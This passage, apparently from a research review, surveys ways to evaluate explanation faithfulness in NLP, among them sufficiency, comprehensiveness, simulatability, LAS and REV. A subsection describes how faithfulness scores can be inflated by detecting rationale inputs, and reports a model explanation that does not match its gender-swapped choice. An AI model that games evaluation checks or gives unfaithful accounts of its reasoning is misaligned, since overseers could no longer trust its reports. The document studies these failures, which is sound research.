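- One WikiAttack comment contains two attacks, and the annotator marked only one of them. The rationale has a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other attack is enough for the classifier.
- An e-SNLI premise has a man who "sits" on a couch, and the hypothesis has him "laying" down on it. A rationale of these two words gives a person the contradiction, but its sufficiency is 0.002 because RoBERTa hadn't learned to recognise the contradiction from them.

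### Testing accuracy on the rationale alone

A model can lose confidence without changing its predicted label, so Carton and colleagues also measured sufficiency-accuracy, the share of texts that RoBERTa labels correctly when it sees only the rationale. They compared three set-ups: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts and testing on rationales, and training and testing on rationales.

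In four of the six datasets, at least one of the set-ups that tested on rationales gave better accuracy than the full texts, even though the full texts contain everything in the rationales. By this standard, human rationales did well on FEVER, MultiRC and Movies, had mixed results on e-SNLI, and did poorly on SST and WikiAttack.

These results don't follow the probability scores closely. Human rationales in MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency score, about 0.85, but when a model trained on full texts was given only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. A MultiRC rationale is a few relevant sentences from a passage of about 320 words, so removing the rest probably removes distractions. Carton and colleagues suggest that the accuracy test might help predict whether a dataset's rationales can improve training.

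Training on rationales instead of full texts also raised accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets. The gain was significant on e-SNLI, but part of it may come from the different marking rules for each label. Annotators marked about 16% of the words in neutral pairs, all in the hypothesis, compared with nearly 40% in entailment pairs. A model trained on rationales can learn to predict the label from the number and position of the marked words, much as the second network could in the example of Yu and colleagues. High accuracy on rationales therefore doesn't prove that the meaning of the marked words is enough to predict the label.

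### Redundant, irrelevant and interdependent words

A rationale that contains the entire text is perfectly sufficient, even after normalisation. To find out how much of a rationale is necessary, Carton and colleagues removed its words at random, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and recalculated both normalised scores at each step. They averaged the scores over several random trials and plotted them as fidelity curves. Each word removed from the rationale goes back into the remainder, so the two curves are more informative together than separately.

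In the example review, "superb" and "moving" are redundant if either one is enough for a positive prediction. Removing "superb" from the rationale barely affects sufficiency, because "moving" is still there. Comprehensiveness falls sharply, because the classifier can predict "positive" from "superb" in the rest of the review. The word "and" is irrelevant, so adding it to the rationale or removing it changes neither score much.

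Some words are useful only together. If a MultiRC question requires two sentences, removing one from the rationale makes the rationale insufficient. The removed sentence becomes part of the remaining text, but the classifier still can't answer from that text without the other sentence, so comprehensiveness falls slowly.

| The rationale consists mostly of | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
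|---|---|---|
| Words that are each informative, with little excess | quickly | quickly |
| Redundant words | slowly | quickly |
| Irrelevant words | slowly | slowly |
| Interdependent words | quickly | slowly |

The rationales in Movies, SST and WikiAttack were largely redundant for RoBERTa. This is unsurprising, since reviewers who like a film tend to praise it more than once. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words were interdependent. For FEVER, both curves fell quickly, which indicates a concise rationale under Carton and colleagues' own scheme, although they describe it as a sign of irrelevant words. Conciseness also fits the dataset better, because each FEVER rationale here is a single continuous passage.

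The task is to label a single text in the three datasets with redundant rationales, and to judge how two texts are related in the other three. The type of task may explain the difference in redundancy, but with only six datasets, Carton and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of the annotation instructions.

### The objection that fragments are unnatural

Classifiers usually train on whole sentences rather than fragments like "The plot drags but the is". A classifier may be less confident on such a fragment because important words are missing or because its training data contained no similar text.

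The second effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it with a classifier that labelled 76.68% of ordinary images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there and the first classifier couldn't use it. The size of the effect may be different for text, where neighbouring words repeat each other less than neighbouring pixels do.

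Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but its output on unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as the random values it started training with.

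Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word, and recording the change in the prediction. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token, but the token never appeared in the training data, so nothing the model learned there determines that prediction.

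#### Masking instead of deleting

One response is to hide words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing the same random words with each and measuring how much accuracy fell for BERT and RoBERTa models trained on two datasets. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or prevented the model from attending to them. For RoBERTa on film-review sentences, deleting words reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the best method. For BERT on the same dataset, replacing the removed words' numerical representations with zeros reduced it by up to 10.45 points more.

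Kamp and colleagues, however, found that deletion and masking gave similar sufficiency scores for four models, including two that had never trained with a mask token. The choice may therefore matter little for averages over a dataset, but this doesn't show that either kind of fragment is natural, since both could distort the scores equally. Even BERT and RoBERTa were trained on texts with only about 15% of the words hidden, whereas a sufficiency test may hide nearly all of them.

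*When Explainability Meets Privacy* includes "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly blank out parts of each word's numerical representation instead of removing the word completely. For words with high importance scores, the sufficiency measure keeps more of the representation and the comprehensiveness measure keeps less. Practice still varies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses mask tokens.

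#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to remove the supposedly important features from all the training and test data and train a new model. If the new model is much less accurate, the features probably mattered. They tested this method on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

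But retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy may also stay high because the remaining features contain the same information. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that the procedure takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct label, because the pattern of removed words may depend on the label. Carton and colleagues' training on rationales can leak the label in the same way, as the marking rules of e-SNLI show.

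#### Training the model on fragments from the start

Researchers who train their own classifier can include fragments in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

The adaptation changed the explanation scores considerably. Hase and colleagues searched for rationales by trying random sets of words and keeping the best-scoring set. In natural language inference, the rationales they found raised an ordinary model's confidence by 1.5 points but lowered an adapted model's by 15.4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the chosen words lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points and an adapted model's by 32. The ordinary models seemed easier to explain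 because it was easier to find a fragment that pushed their confidence to an extreme.

Madsen and colleagues hide anywhere from none to all of the words in half of the training examples. They then check statistically whether the model's internal response to a masked test text resembles its response to masked texts in general, before they compare hiding the important words with hiding random ones. They applied the method to 16 datasets, and explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful.

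*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines faithfulness so that a test counts only if the model has trained on the kind of altered input the test uses. Most published sufficiency scores for ordinary classifiers would fail this requirement. It seems too strict for roughly comparing explanation methods on a single model, but reasonable for any claim about how sufficient a rationale is in absolute terms. It also doesn't help with a classifier that nobody can retrain.

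#### How to get a high score without a better explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed how easily someone could exploit the difference between fragments and whole texts. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, a rationale or a remainder. Their system then returned the original classifier's prediction for full texts, full confidence in the label for rationales, and no confidence in it for remainders.

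On Movies, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the classifier's accuracy on full reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best method scored without it. A model trained directly for high scores, as in UNIREX, might learn some of the same behaviour, so its scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than those of a model trained only to classify.

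Training on fragments doesn't prevent every such trick. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which tests rationales on a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They got the best possible scores by choosing words that merely encode the label. Yu and colleagues added their comprehensiveness condition because of this kind of cheating.

### When the criteria disagree

Both measures are still widely used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether explanations of large language models stay faithful after researchers remove some of the models' attention layers. But sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour opposite explanations, even when the probabilities they are calculated from are reliable.

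Suppose one explanation of the film review marks only "superb". The classifier gives 0.88 for positive when it sees that word alone, and 0.80 when it sees everything else. Another explanation marks "drags", "superb" and "moving", which give 0.70 alone and leave 0.50 when removed. With 0.90 for the full text, the scores are:

| Marked words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.98 | 0.10 |
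| drags, superb, moving | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first explanation is more sufficient and the second is more comprehensive. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion called infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each word a numerical importance. It measures how badly those numbers predict the changes in the model's output when someone alters the input:

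infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If an explanation gives "superb" an importance of 0.30 but removing the word lowers the probability by only 0.10, the squared error for that test is 0.04. An explanation can have small errors for individual words and still lead to a rationale that isn't sufficient.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve this, because a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, and marking words doesn't specify which claim about the model is being made. It may mean "these words are enough for the prediction", which sufficiency tests, or "the prediction depends on these words", which comprehensiveness tests. The argument is convincing, and if it is right, training a model on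 fragments can make each score more trustworthy but can't determine which score to use.

That decision depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method proposed by Wells Fargo researchers divides the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. Dividing the effect is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for the score, but it may not direct the applicant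 to the most useful correction or to a harmful error in the record.

The annotators' instructions can guide the same choice for human rationales. FEVER's annotators needed only enough evidence to judge a claim, so sufficiency is the right test. Low comprehensiveness isn't a fault there if Wikipedia states the fact twice. Comprehensiveness matters more for WikiAttack, where the marks should cover every attack. If a classifier still detects an attack with the marked words removed, either the annotator missed one or the classifier is reacting to something that isn't an attack.

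## Whether a written explanation helps someone predict the answer

A sufficiency test shows a classifier some of the words of the original text. A free-text explanation contains words of its own, so researchers usually test it differently. They give it to an observer along with the text and check whether the observer gets better at predicting the answer. The improvement is the explanation's simulatability:

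simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an observer labels 70% of reviews correctly from the text alone and 82% with explanations, simulatability is 0.12. It is negative when the explanations mislead the observer.

The observer can be a person or another model. People are the natural choice for explanations that people will read, but studies with people are slow and expensive, and one with a few dozen participants can easily miss a small effect. A model can make thousands of predictions, but an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

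### Predicting the right answer or the model's answer

Studies also differ in what the observer has to predict. A human explanation justifies the correct label, so the observer tries to predict that label. When a model has explained its own answer, the observer tries to predict that answer, even if it is wrong.

Suppose the classifier that relies on "but the" is given the review "The first film was dull but the sequel is worse" and predicts positive. The explanation "The reviewer dislikes both films" leads an observer to answer negative, which is the correct label but not the classifier's prediction. The explanation "The review contains the phrase 'but the'" helps an observer who knows that the classifier relies on this phrase to predict its answer, but does not help the observer label the review correctly.

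Predicting a model's output is hard to separate from predicting the correct answer when the model is usually right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses a film-review classifier that is 93.5% accurate. An observer who always gave the correct label would match the classifier's output 93.5% of the time without knowing anything about how it works.

Model observers seem to do something like this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and had them predict its output on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. On the film-review dataset IMDB, the observers' predictions matched the correct labels nearly 100% of the time, with or without explanations. On several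 datasets, observers given only the task description and label names scored above 0.7, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for them too.

Explanations slightly improved predictions for three of the four observers. The improvement was clearest when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the observers weren't ignoring the explanations completely. Telling the observer to simulate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

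One remedy is to replace the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the observer has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then one that just named the predicted class. From it, the observer could learn that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", for example, but not why the classifier had chosen it. They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the model's errors.

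### Adding two gains together

Yao and colleagues study human explanations, so their observer is a model that tries to predict the correct answer. They argue that ordinary simulatability is unfair to explanations because it tests them on a model that has never trained with any. Their TREU score adds a second gain, from a model that has. They fine-tune one copy of a model on questions alone and another on questions with human explanations, then measure three accuracies:

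- **A:** the copy trained with explanations, tested with explanations
- **B:** the copy trained without explanations, tested without explanations
- **C:** the copy trained without explanations, tested with explanations

TREU = (A − B) + (C − B)

The second part, C − B, is ordinary simulatability. For e-SNLI and the language model T5, the score is:

TREU = (0.981 − 0.907) + (0.676 − 0.907) = 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157

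Yao and colleagues calculated the score for five datasets and two models, T5 and BART. In one of the datasets, ComVE, the task is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. In the table, the first number in each sum is the gain with training and the second is the gain or loss without it.

| Dataset | T5 accuracy without explanations | T5 TREU | BART accuracy without explanations | BART TREU |
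|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.417 + 0.174 = 0.591 | 0.428 | 0.473 + 0.010 = 0.483 |
| CoS-E, later version | 0.608 | 0.195 + 0.002 = 0.197 | 0.443 | 0.257 + 0.006 = 0.263 |
| CoS-E, first version | 0.695 | 0.183 − 0.050 = 0.133 | 0.512 | 0.278 − 0.026 = 0.252 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157 | 0.888 | 0.090 − 0.230 = −0.140 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.069 − 0.353 = −0.284 | 0.812 | 0.052 − 0.216 = −0.164 |

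TREU ranks the datasets in the same order for both models, while simulatability alone reverses the order of e-SNLI and ComVE for BART. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that TREU is the better measure. The evidence is weak because the two datasets differ by only 0.014 in simulatability for BART. The gain with training alone also reverses only one pair, the two versions of CoS-E.

The sum also obscures how explanations help models trained with them. In all ten cases, these models answered more questions correctly when they were given explanations, yet e-SNLI and ComVE have negative scores. Explanations that had no effect would score 0 and rank above them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a negative score doesn't mean the explanations are useless, and they suggest looking at the two parts separately, so the purpose of the total is unclear.

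The total also favours datasets on which the model makes many errors without explanations. T5 gets only 9.3% of e-SNLI wrong without them, so the first gain can't exceed 0.093. Training with explanations removes 80% of those errors, but only 50% of the errors on the later version of CoS-E, which ranks two places higher.

The losses depend heavily on the label. On e-SNLI, T5's score is 0.13 for entailment and 0.094 for contradiction, but −0.483 for neutral. BART's score for contradiction is also negative, at −0.271. Yao and colleagues suspect that annotators explained these labels with negations and counterexamples, which the models misinterpreted, and they advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. That advice seems premature, because ECQA's explanations also contain plenty of negation, and the losses disappear once a model has trained with explanations. More likely, the losses occurred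 because the first copy had never seen input in this format. Sufficiency tests have the same problem when they show a classifier fragments of sentences.

### Reasons or answers given away

ECQA has the highest score because its explanations raise T5's accuracy from 0.572 to 0.989. Such a large jump to nearly perfect accuracy is suspicious. ECQA's annotators also refuted the wrong options, so a reader who knew nothing about frisbees could still use the frisbee explanation to choose "air" by elimination.

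Further experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to look for the answer in the explanation. They trained copies of T5 on between 10% and 100% of the data. More data barely improved the copies given explanations in both training and testing, so training on about 760 ECQA questions worked almost as well as training on 7,598. When these copies were tested without explanations, they did worse than copies that had never trained with any. The researchers conclude that the models didn't learn the knowledge in the explanations.

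Most of ECQA's rise therefore probably comes from explanations that give away the answer. We can't tell how much from accuracy alone, because a good argument for an answer also has to make clear which answer it supports. Corrections for label leakage try to separate the effect of revealing the answer from the effect of the argument.

### Taking the explanation away at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by never showing explanations at test time. A teacher, which can be a person or a model, labels some texts and explains the labels. One student model trains on the texts and labels, and another also trains on the explanations. Both then label new texts without any explanations:

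value of the explanations = agreement with the teacher after training with explanations − agreement with the teacher after training without them

They compare this to an applicant studying a university's past admissions decisions. The committee's comments are valuable if they help the applicant predict future decisions. A comment like "We received far too many applications" would not help.

This standard is stricter because repeating the answer doesn't improve an explanation's score. The student already has the answer to every training example, and at test time it has no explanation to copy from. The explanation has to include information that applies to other texts, such as which kinds of phrase matter in a review.

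To check this, Pruthi and colleagues made up meaningless rationales for the film-review classifier. They marked the first tenth of the words if the classifier had predicted positive and the next tenth if it had predicted negative. Anyone who saw these marks at test time could predict every answer. The researchers trained students on 1,000 reviews using attention regularisation, and the meaningless marks lowered agreement with the teacher from 91.5% to 82.8%. Marking the words the teacher attended to most raised agreement from 91.5% to 93.9%.

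The protection isn't complete. In another experiment, the student was an older kind of neural network that learned to predict the marked words as well as the label. With 4,000 reviews, it agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without explanations, 75.8% with randomly marked words and 77.4% with the meaningless marks. The extra task itself seems to have helped, so a fair comparison needs a student trained on random marks as well as one trained on none.

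Human rationales did well by this standard. On the film reviews that Zaidan's team collected, attention regularisation raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Students did worse as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks. But students that learned to predict the marks as a second task gained nothing with 600 reviews and only 1.4 points with 1,200. A low score can therefore result from a poor method of using the explanations, even when the explanations are informative.

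Sufficiency is a poor guide to what a student can learn from rationales that models produce. Pruthi and colleagues also compared their results with sufficiency on rationales that seven explanation methods produced from the film-review classifier. The most sufficient rationales came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of a text. The classifier lost only 0.06 of its confidence when given LIME's words alone. But a student that trained on those words with attention regularisation did no better than one that trained without explanations. Averaged over all the students, the rank correlation between the new criterion and the two older ones, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, was 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

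The criterion can also be a training goal. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises a model's explanations for how well they teach a student.

People are much less reliable students. Pruthi and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to study 40 reviews with the classifier's predictions and highlighted words, then predict its output on 20 more without highlights. The classifier had misclassified half of the reviews. Workers predicted its output correctly 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after attention's and 75% after random ones. With ten people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant.

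### Predicting a model's answers to altered inputs

Most recent studies of language models' written explanations of their own answers test the explanations on altered inputs. An observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. An explanation that only repeats the first answer does little to help the observer make this prediction.

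Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most of their questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The altered question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers for 7,000 such pairs. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

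normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The normalised gain averaged 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For the model Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.6%, but even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

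Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed similar or smaller drops. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but most of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model.

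Average scores also don't show that in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

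#### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

These observers were all models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people. They predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions and were told to give the model's likely answer, not their own. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Despite the small gain in accuracy, people could end up worse off if their added confidence leads them to check the model less carefully.

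Model observers gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, a model observer's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results from model observers are therefore weak evidence about how much explanations help people.

#### Longer answers and real conversations

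Nobody can predict a model's exact answer when it is a whole paragraph, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks an explanation into separate points and counts how many apply to the model's output on a new input. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a summary should include the key event and any important quotations, its summary of another article should include both. People judged that 81% to 89% of the points held for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. But the study has no comparison without explanations, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway, so the higher figure for summaries may reflect how predictable they are.

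In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A good explanation would let an observer predict this change. The researchers gave a strong observer, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

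Training can make a model's explanations more predictive, but mostly in narrow settings. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when an observer could use their step-by-step reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions included a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the observer had to predict whether removing it would change the answer. Training improved the observer's score by about 35 points on these questions, but by only about 2 points when questions were changed in more general ways. Karvonen and colleagues found that training a model to predict the effect of specific edits carried over to new kinds of prompt, while training it to write open-ended explanations had mixed results.

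#### The same explanations given to an observer and a student

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested the same explanations in both ways. They had language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and used another question about the same passage as the altered input. In one test, they gave the explanations to an observer, GPT-5-mini. In the other, they followed Pruthi's method, training a small student model on the explanations and then testing it without them. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the observer and the student exactly predicted Llama 3 8B's answers.

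| Explanation | Observer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 |
| The most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped the observer a lot but did not help the student. This is probably because the observer's prompt contained the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so the quote supplied some of the missing text, while the student could already read the whole passage. Step-by-step reasoning helped both, but the student's gain varied widely and was only 3.3 points when it was learning to imitate Mistral 7B. For that model, explanations written after the answer gave the student a slightly larger gain, 4.3 points, even though they had helped the observer far less.

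## Telling new information from a restated answer

StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. An observer who reads "The answer is true" instead will also get the question right, but won't learn why.

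The bare answer gets the best possible score on any test that shows an observer the explanation and counts correct predictions, because no explanation can raise accuracy above 100%. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much different explanations of StrategyQA answers improved a model's accuracy. The human-written facts improved it by 0.138 and the bare answer by 0.406. The facts followed by the answer also scored 0.406, so adding the facts to the answer did not change the score.

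### What should count as leakage

An explanation of the Chuck Norris answer could give it away in at least three ways:

- **Stating it:** "The answer is true."
- **Paraphrasing the question and answer:** "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- **Implying it:** "Chuck Norris is a person, and people can ride horses."

Only the last of these gives a reason. But it also lets anyone who knows the question work out the answer, so it would count as leakage too under a strict definition.

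*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, defines leakage just as strictly. If a student has to calculate 2 × 12, a tutor that writes "20 + 4" has leaked the answer. So has a tutor that explains how wind moves sand dunes before the student has thought it through. This rule suits tutoring, where the student should do the reasoning. But an explanation should contain the reasoning, and the same rule would penalise it for being complete. Reasons that imply the answer therefore shouldn't count as leakage. A good metric would give credit for the reason and none for the restatement, even when both are in the same sentence.

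Telling new information from a restated answer is hard to do automatically. A common test for leakage is whether a model can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this test to estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. But the test can't distinguish a bare answer from a good argument. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) even uses almost the same measurement as a sign of quality, calling a model's reasoning sufficient if it leads to the same answer with and without the question. Hase and colleagues don't consider a leaking explanation bad either, but they wanted to stop leakage from dominating the score.

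### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) uses a T5 model as the observer. During training they randomly hide either the text or the explanation, so that the observer learns to work with one or both. They then calculate the score in three steps:

1. Show the observer only the explanation. If it predicts the answer correctly, the explanation counts as leaking.
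2. Find each explanation's gain. This is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction from the text alone into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages.

LAS = (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.40, while the other 15 have an average gain of −0.10. Plain simulatability is 0.325, because the leaking explanations make up most of the average. LAS is 0.15.

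Human explanations scored 14.7 percentage points on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The best model-written explanations scored 10.3 and 6.7. These explanations came from a system that writes one for every possible answer before it chooses an answer.

Three of the researchers checked the observer model by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but their gains correlated only weakly (0.29). In 87 of the 214 cases that the model classed as non-leaking, the researchers could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't avoid the problem, because crowdworkers' ratings depended more on whether the explanation alone gave away the answer than on whether it helped the observer.

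LAS is unreliable when leakage is very common. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty, so its average is undefined. This happened when Jiang and colleagues added "The answer is true" or "The answer is false" to each StrategyQA explanation. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is also misleading when all but one explanation leak, because that one explanation determines half of it. If the others have an average gain of 0.40, LAS is 0.70 if the non-leaking explanation corrects a wrong prediction and −0.30 if it makes a correct one wrong.

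LAS gives leaking explanations less weight as a group, but within that group it still scores a bare answer higher than a good argument. On ECQA, Jiang and colleagues found LAS scores of 0.506 for the bare answer, 0.425 for a restatement of the question and answer, and 0.365 for the human explanation, the reverse of the order they wanted.

### Information that a model can use

Two later metrics, REV and RORA, measure information instead of accuracy. The standard measure, mutual information, is unsuitable here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document. The encrypted version has as much mutual information with the document's topic as the original, since an unlimited reader could decrypt it, but in practice it is useless without the key.

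*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to a chosen set of models, V. An input's V-information is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in that set. Hewitt and colleagues extended this to conditional V-information, which is how much an input helps these models beyond what they can already get from a baseline. They used it to study what the layers of a language model reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. For explanations, the formula is:

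I(explanation → answer | baseline) = H(answer | baseline) − H(answer | baseline, explanation)

H is the average of −ln p(correct answer) for the best model in V that receives those inputs. In practice, researchers fine-tune one model with the explanations and one without, and treat each as the best model in V for its inputs.

Suppose there are only two questions, and the baseline is the question itself:

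| | p(correct) from the question | p(correct) with the explanation | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.50 | 0.80 | ln(0.80 ÷ 0.50) = 0.47 |
| Second question | 0.60 | 0.50 | ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60) = −0.18 |

The conditional V-information is the average, 0.14. Accuracy would miss both changes if the predicted answers stayed the same.

A bare answer would also do extremely well here, scoring about 0.60, because it would raise both probabilities to nearly 1. The formula corrects for leakage only if the researcher chooses a suitable baseline or set of models. REV changes the baseline, and RORA changes the models.

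### REV: information beyond a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a vacuous explanation as the baseline. This is a sentence that combines the question and answer without giving a reason. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They fine-tune one T5 model to predict the answer from the vacuous explanation, and another to predict it from the vacuous explanation and the real one together. The score is:

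REV = ln p(answer | vacuous explanation, explanation) − ln p(answer | vacuous explanation)

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60. If an explanation about cold slowing decay raises that probability to 0.90, REV is 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the vacuous sentence leaves the probability at 0.60 and scores 0. An explanation that points to another option and lowers the probability of "refrigerator" to 0.30 scores −0.69.

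Human explanations had an average REV score of 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues say that most of the human explanations in e-SNLI follow a template such as "A implies B". They also asked crowdworkers how much information the explanations added for 230 ECQA questions. The workers ranked the human explanations and three kinds of model explanation in the same order as their REV scores.

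REV measures how well an explanation supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. GPT-3 and another language model, LaMDA, reasoned step by step about commonsense questions. Their reasoning had similar average REV scores, 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

The main weakness is that the baseline contains the answer. This matters less for a question like the one about mushrooms, because a model that sees only the vacuous sentence still has to work out which part was the answer. But "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" can only mean that the answer is true, so the baseline leaves almost no uncertainty for a good explanation to remove.

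REV's baseline also replaces the question, so its models never see the original wording. An explanation that only repeats the question therefore gives them new information. Jiang and colleagues found that such an explanation scored 0.436, well above REV's score for the human explanations in either of their datasets.

### RORA: an evaluator that ignores the leak

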